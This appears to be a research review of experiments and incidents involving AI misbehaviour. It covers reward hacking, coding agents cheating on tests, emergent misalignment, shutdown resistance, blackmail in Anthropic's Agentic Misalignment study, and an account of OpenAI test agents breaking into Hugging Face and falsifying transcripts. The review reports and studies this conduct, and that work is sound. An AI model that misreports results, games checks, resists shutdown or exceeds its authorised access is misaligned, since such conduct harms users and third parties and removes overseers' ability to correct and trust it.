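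The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky actions. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users could not see this. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

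At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. To make the therapy conversations more realistic, Williams and colleagues then had only some users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest suitable advice. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original.

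The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of making the booking, which is harder to detect. The filter was a second proxy, and the model learned behaviour that satisfied both the filter and the users.

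The experiment involved no real people, so it does not establish how many users would reward harmful advice. It does show that a developer cannot rely on the rarity of such users to prevent harm. This is a fairly direct proxy failure, because training raises the rating by sacrificing the user's long-term welfare, which the rating omits. The model need not plan to gain power, although it does influence the people who rate it.

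### Cheating by coding agents

Developers can measure success on programming tasks more objectively, with tests that check whether a program gives the right output. An agent with access to the tests may find it easier to defeat them than to solve the problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast numerical program, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already calculated. The program also disabled the step the software needed to time it accurately.

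The o3 model cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one broad set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where o3 could read the entire scoring program. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR may have missed some cases of cheating.

METR also tested whether instructions would help, by adding different sentences to a task about making a program more efficient. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

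| Added to the prompt | Runs out of 20 in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The program will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. Ignorance of the designers' wishes can't fully explain the cheating either. After o3 made one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered yes. Human programmers who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

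Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating without judging each case by hand. They altered the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while a test required 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

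GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the harder tasks, which involve repairing real software, when the researchers had changed one expected answer. It passed only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change. In another version, the researchers added a contradictory test next to the correct one. The table gives the cheating rates for that version of the software repair tasks.

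| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and an option to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller reduction than for the others |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

Wording had a far greater effect on the short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test instead of writing code to get round it. For o3, the rate fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

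These results seem to conflict with METR's, perhaps because METR mostly told o3 what not to do. The stricter prompt in ImpossibleBench also described an acceptable way to fail, and the option to stop let agents end the task by asking for human help. An agent that gets no credit for admitting failure may keep trying until cheating is the only option left. Consistent with this, allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent.

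Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their performance, and it mainly stopped cheating by models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that usually cheated by editing. It did not prevent subtler tricks, such as creating a special kind of number that the computer treats as equal to any other.

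Newer models still exploit flawed measures. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, which METR ran in early 2026. In June, the software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software repair tasks. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The same month, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any public model it had tested in the same way.

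It is less clear whether ability itself makes cheating more common. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in their test cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, where more capable models cheated less. Rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they offer different opportunities to cheat and define cheating differently. Looking up a published fix, for instance, defeats the purpose of a test but might be sensible in ordinary work.

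### Whether cheating reveals a goal

An agent can cheat out of habit. For example, it may have learned to skip difficult tests because doing so once raised its score, without representing the score or aiming to raise it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore uses the word "cheating" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

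In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such habits from reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. If the first copy uses it 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

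The team applied this to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. In honesty tests, beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected willingness to break a promise much more in a late version than in an early one. Another late version was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

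Turner argued that training on a reward need not make the reward an agent's goal. The o3 results are compatible with that, but they show that heavy training can make a model increasingly responsive to whatever it predicts will earn reward. The method cannot determine whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The released version of o3 had further training, so the gap may be a different size in that version.

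### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns to cheat in training will also misbehave in other ways. The researchers taught a model three ways to cheat at programming tasks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on invented documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks like those Anthropic uses for its own products, where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before the tests could run and reported success. Another altered the testing software to record a pass, and the third returned an object that tested as equal to any correct answer.

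Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to the training tasks. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitoring systems and sabotage of safety research among the behaviours that became much more common. Training on the documents alone had not raised Anthropic's overall measure of misalignment, which suggests that successful cheating caused the worse behaviour. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

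The most successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct spread much less. One possible explanation is that a model comes to behave badly in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission, because then it is only doing as it was told. Rogero notes that researchers have a limited understanding of why the method works, that it has known gaps, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

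In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI tried to reproduce the study with openly available models. They trained four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, with the same three cheats available. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. When the knowledge came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

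The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The worst model trained on documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases when tested on whether it would frame a colleague, but in only 4 per cent when tested on whether it would disrupt a monitor. In a second run of the same training, the figures were 39 and 10 per cent. Models given the same reinforcement learning without the chance to cheat sometimes became slightly worse too, so cheating may not account for the whole increase. In the two larger models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's finding.

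The remedy, inoculation prompting, did not clearly work either. In six runs with the smaller Olmo model, each with a different instruction about cheating, the most misconduct in the two evaluations about colleagues and monitors came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, since it comes from one small model and one run per instruction. Golechha and colleagues also measured misconduct differently from Anthropic. They dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations and used a stricter judge, because the original judges sometimes counted confused or empty answers as misaligned. They suggest that larger models, or tasks that allow more kinds of cheating, might produce the effect more reliably.

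In a later Anthropic experiment with a much more capable model, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They then placed it in simulations, some based on real incidents, including the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

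These results connect the two concerns more closely than the earlier studies do. Training on a flawed measure produced an agent that gained access to computers to raise its score, which is an instrumental subgoal in Bostrom's sense. But its aims seem to have been short-term. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to earn reward beyond the current task, and the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Such an agent could do serious damage during a task without planning to gain lasting control. The absence of longer-term aims is less certain than the attacks, because the researchers report that ordinary evaluations did not easily reveal that the model was misaligned at all.

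## Experiments on shutdown, self-preservation and resource gathering

Researchers have also tested directly whether language-model agents will resist shutdown or take resources they should not have. In tests from late 2026, agents usually stopped when told to, but rates of resistance ranged from zero to more than 60 per cent, depending on the model and situation.

### How current agents respond to shutdown

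In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted ordinary programming work with shutdown messages. They took 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent. At ten points in each record they inserted one of six messages, and seven models then continued the conversation. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the shutdown order came from their operator.

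Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much more resistance when agents had to make decisions about themselves. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent finds a fault in its own dose checks and has to file a report that will get it deactivated. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as self-preserving if it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. Across fifteen models, agents did so in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for the older Gemini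 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the self-preserving episodes, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the user did not get the outcome they needed.

Every scenario behind the higher figure applied at least seven of eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or the absence of any later review, so the figure does not estimate how agents behave in everyday use. It also relies on a broad definition, which counts handing the decision back to the person who delegated it as delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 often did this, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable. The lower figures, by contrast, could miss some self-preservation. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

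### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

Much of this work followed a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep working. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in early trials OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow shutdown. The full study covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

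The results depended heavily on the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others. The position of the instruction also mattered, and some models resisted in up to 97 per cent of runs despite being explicitly told to allow shutdown.

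In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind asked whether the models were simply unsure which instruction to follow. They built a similar test in which shutting down kept the model from submitting its answers. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem, and so triggered the shutdown, immediately after the warning. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

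| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance under those exact conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent. The wording still mattered, since Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well in the same test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive but reveals a risk of accidents when instructions conflict.

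A critic in the online discussion replied that instrumental convergence never required a survival drive. An agent that avoids shutdown because it has problems left to solve is treating survival as a means, just as Omohundro's chess robot does. One of the investigators answered that the goal's source matters. If the goal comes from the prompt, the user can add an instruction that obeying people takes priority. That instruction may not work if the agent carries its own goal from one situation to the next.

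The critic is right that a drive to finish the task is a kind of instrumental explanation, not an alternative to one. But it predicts that models will resist shutdown only while the task is unfinished. The last row of the table fits that prediction, since every model shut down once the problems were done. A model with goals beyond the task would still have had a reason to stay on.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that Palisade tested only one kind of task, in which resistance did no significant harm, and that only one of the thirteen models still had a serious problem when given clear instructions. The newer experiments partly answer the first point. Biyani and colleagues used 150 different tasks and sessions and still found that 12 to 26 per cent of non-compliant responses put the task ahead of stopping, depending on the setting. In one case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 confirmed that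 a shutdown order was genuine, then postponed stopping because it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it.

Another common reason for non-compliance was doubt about who sent the order, especially on Terminal-Bench. Without the signature check, non-compliance there rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5. Some of this caution is useful. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown orders in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

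Suspicion can't explain every case, because 61 per cent of non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed the order. Even in those sessions, some of the failures may have been clumsy attempts to comply. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

### Testing whether usefulness matters

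If agents take resources or resist shutdown as a means to their goals, they should do so more often when it helps them reach those goals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's cloud credits, using an account with a higher computing quota and interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, making 1,680 runs.

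They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The most informative comparisons involved 210 runs each.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Useful but forbidden | Blocked | 37 |
| Useful and permitted | Works | 17 |
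| Useless but permitted | Works | 1 |

The last two rows are some of the clearest evidence for an instrumental explanation. The agents had permission in both, and almost never took the shortcut when it did not help with the task. Neither describing the task as critical nor adding language about the agent's existence raised the rate.

In most of the cases the researchers confirmed on review, the agent had tried the official procedure first. When that procedure left a service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4. In ImpossibleBench, agents also cheated less when they could stop and ask for help.

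These agents took the resources they needed for one task and did not build up more for later use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that the agents planned coherently against their users.

### Threats to the agent itself

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tried to separate the effects of a threat to the agent from those of a conflict over its goals. The researchers gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to protect their goals, so these figures cannot be applied to ordinary use.

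A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction alone led some models to leak confidential documents. In another condition, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and described a successor with exactly the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted the description of the successor, some reasoned that shutting down such a useful system must be bad for the company, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

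A drive to finish an assigned task does not explain this last result well, and neither does a simple instrumental account. A better system with the same goals would presumably achieve more, so a model that believed the description should have accepted replacement, unless it valued its own survival for its own sake or was imitating a character that did.

Training can reduce this behaviour. Chin reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that more recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original test. In later simulations, Anthropic still found other kinds of misconduct, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

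Zhang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes protect themselves and sometimes their work. In 12 scenarios, the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data. The share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the desired outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Episodes where the agent cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while those where it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the researchers instead arranged for the work to continue without the agent, the share citing the task roughly halved and the share citing the agent's own fate did not change.

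An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers also changed whom a decision would harm. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. But they did not always favour themselves. They broke a cost-cutting rule in 64 per cent of episodes to save an ordinary software tool, and in 51 per cent when the rule applied to the agent itself, a difference that could be due to chance. A coding agent resisted deleting its own memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

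### Role-play and awareness of being tested

A model may also act as it does because of the role the prompt assigns it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models test results for a current system and a slightly better successor. They asked each model twice whether to upgrade, once as the current system and once as the successor. They counted a response pair as biased if the model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the successor. Of 23 models, 13 did so in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

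This bias is a good reason not to let an agent decide on its own replacement, but it is weak evidence that models want to survive, because a model that argued for whichever side the prompt assigned to it would get the worst possible score. More reasoning reduced the bias. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length showed it in 33.2 per cent of scenarios, compared with 76.6 per cent for the ordinary version.

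An agent with access to real tools can do damage even while role-playing. Role-play also makes its behaviour harder to predict, because a small change in the story might change the part it plays.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. In the maths experiment, suspicion may instead have made models less likely to comply. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction to do so, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

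Awareness of being tested does not seem to be the main cause of self-preservation in the newer experiments. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B described almost every episode that Zhang and colleagues examined as a probable test, yet still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of them. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also found some resistance in the developer sessions, which other models rated about as likely to be tests as they rated transcripts of real use.

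### Effects of prompts and training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He and colleagues, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, avoiding monitoring, pretending to be aligned and other deception. The paper compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because models from different developers differ in much more than their training method.

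Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by testing saved versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The share of answers containing instrumental reasoning was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 per cent after it had learned from comparisons between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, the share reached 46.1 per cent early on, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the share fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first stage and the last.

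The early peak is uncertain, because two judging models agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at that point. They agreed on 88 per cent at the end, so the final decline is more certain. The decline is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined towards instrumental subgoals. But this kind of training rewards correct answers to separate problems, which gives a model little use for survival or resources. Training on long projects might have a different effect.

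Prompts can change the results even more. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short passages to the same 76 scenarios. The first was an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and preserve the ability to act. The second was an instruction to be open and comply with human overrides. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7 per cent of its answers with the first passage and 2.8 per cent with the second. The difference was smaller for the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, at 60.0 per cent with the first and 25.4 per cent with the second.

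Much of this gap reflects obedience, since the first passage is close to an instruction to behave this way. Hoscilowicz did not report results without either passage, so the experiment does not show how the models behave by default. The findings are encouraging for developers who want to suppress such behaviour with instructions. But Hoscilowicz notes that a malicious user can just as easily steer an openly available model in the other direction.

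### Comparison with the theory

Researchers have tested self-preservation far more than any of the other four subgoals on Bostrom's list, and at least some models have shown it in each of the experiments described here. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

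Agents have shown a limited form of resource acquisition, which falls short of accumulating resources without limit. They took credits that a task required and resisted giving up what they had. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, self-preservation was most common, at 69 per cent, when models were asked to give up access or computing power, and all 15 models showed it.

Fewer controlled tests have examined goal-content integrity. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs, and in a related test tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1 per cent of runs. None of these experiments directly tests Bostrom's other two subgoals, cognitive enhancement and technological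 perfection.

The cleanest test of convergence across final goals would be to give one agent many different goals in an otherwise identical situation, and none of these studies does that. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closest, with seven tasks, but three of them produced 85 per cent of the shortcuts. Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, so this uneven pattern does not refute it, but it is weak evidence of convergence.

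Given the same tasks and opportunities, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. This difference fits Thorstad's point that an agent's other values may outweigh a useful subgoal. In most of these experiments, the agent got its task from the prompt. Biyani and colleagues caution that an agent might resist shutdown more if it were pursuing a misaligned goal acquired in training.

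## Incidents in training, testing and deployment

In an experiment, researchers choose the obstacles and temptations an agent will meet, whereas incidents show what agents have done when nobody meant to provoke bad behaviour. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

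The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents sent one another.

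### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could retrieve the flag through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

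OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

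Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, submitting that flag would have earned a pass. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI was not using any such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it. One agent with a large computing budget took over much of the coordination and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the scoring.

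This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents targeted the company's private data because it might include earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's internal systems. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then using the message board soon joined in, and about 700 took part altogether. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

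The agents found little that would help them fool a scorer. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. On 27 June, its security staff had traced unusual network activity to agents using an earlier message board, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

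### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details the group could share | 66 |
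| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI instead emphasizes that agents looked for solutions to copy. The investigators' account is more convincing, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and the group could already generate any flag it needed but had no way past the check the agents imagined.

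Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using login details it had no right to. A third asked the other agents whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access.

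Such restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which had alerted anyone. One of these had reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task.

### The score as a flawed metric

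ExploitGym scored agents only on whether they submitted the right flag, not on how they got it or whom they harmed, so this is a clear case of the decision-theoretic concern. The impossible tasks made the incentive to cheat unusually strong. The delivery agent could still earn eight points by driving carefully, but an agent with an impossible task could earn nothing by honest work, so any method of cheating that might succeed had a higher expected score.

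For the same reason, the imagined check did not deter the agents. Suppose a method of cheating works half the time and a check catches nine cheats out of ten. The agent then passes 5 per cent of the time by cheating and never by honest work. It also gains from weakening the check, just as the delivery agent gained from cutting the dispatcher's link. A stricter check makes cheating succeed less often, but honest work becomes the better choice only if it earns some reward, or if the agent gets credit for reporting that the task is impossible.

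OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when it let them reason for longer. This resembles the effect of optimisation pressure in the models of proxy failure, although here the pressure came from an already trained agent searching for longer rather than from more training.

Agents tried to falsify transcripts for the same purpose. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so both accounts can be right only if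 the graders and monitors used records other than those transcripts.

### Access, information and allies

The attack also involved instrumental subgoals. Access to other computers, knowledge of the scorer and help from other agents were all useful for passing, and agents pursued them without a clear plan for how each would help. Many shared whatever they found, hoping it would be useful to someone. Across hundreds of different tasks, agents sought the same few things, as Bostrom predicted. However, nearly all of them were copies of one model, and they all wanted to pass the same benchmark, so the incident is weak evidence about agents with very different final goals.

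The agents seem to have sought access only to help with the test. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to attack. It appeared to lose interest after other agents found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. On 13 July, agents gained administrator control of OpenAI's package service, and the investigators do not know what, if anything, the agents did with it.

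The Hugging Face attack fits what METR had observed beforehand. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that sought only a passing score seriously harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. In the terms of Thorstad's distinction, this is evidence that agents pursue useful things by harmful means, but not that they pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity.

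### Agents that gave up their own runs

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off, some of the ExploitGym agents volunteered for experiments that the group needed but that might crash them or ruin their chance of passing. One volunteer never reported back after its experiment, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Coordinators sent recruiters to look for agents with little of their budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

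Some agents were less willing. One delayed its experiment by two hours until another pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that first proposed a way to learn about the scorer from a final submission removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and would lose it by volunteering for the experiment. The results would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each, or two extra passes on average. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a hundredth of its own, but refuse if it cares only about its own score. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to lose even less.

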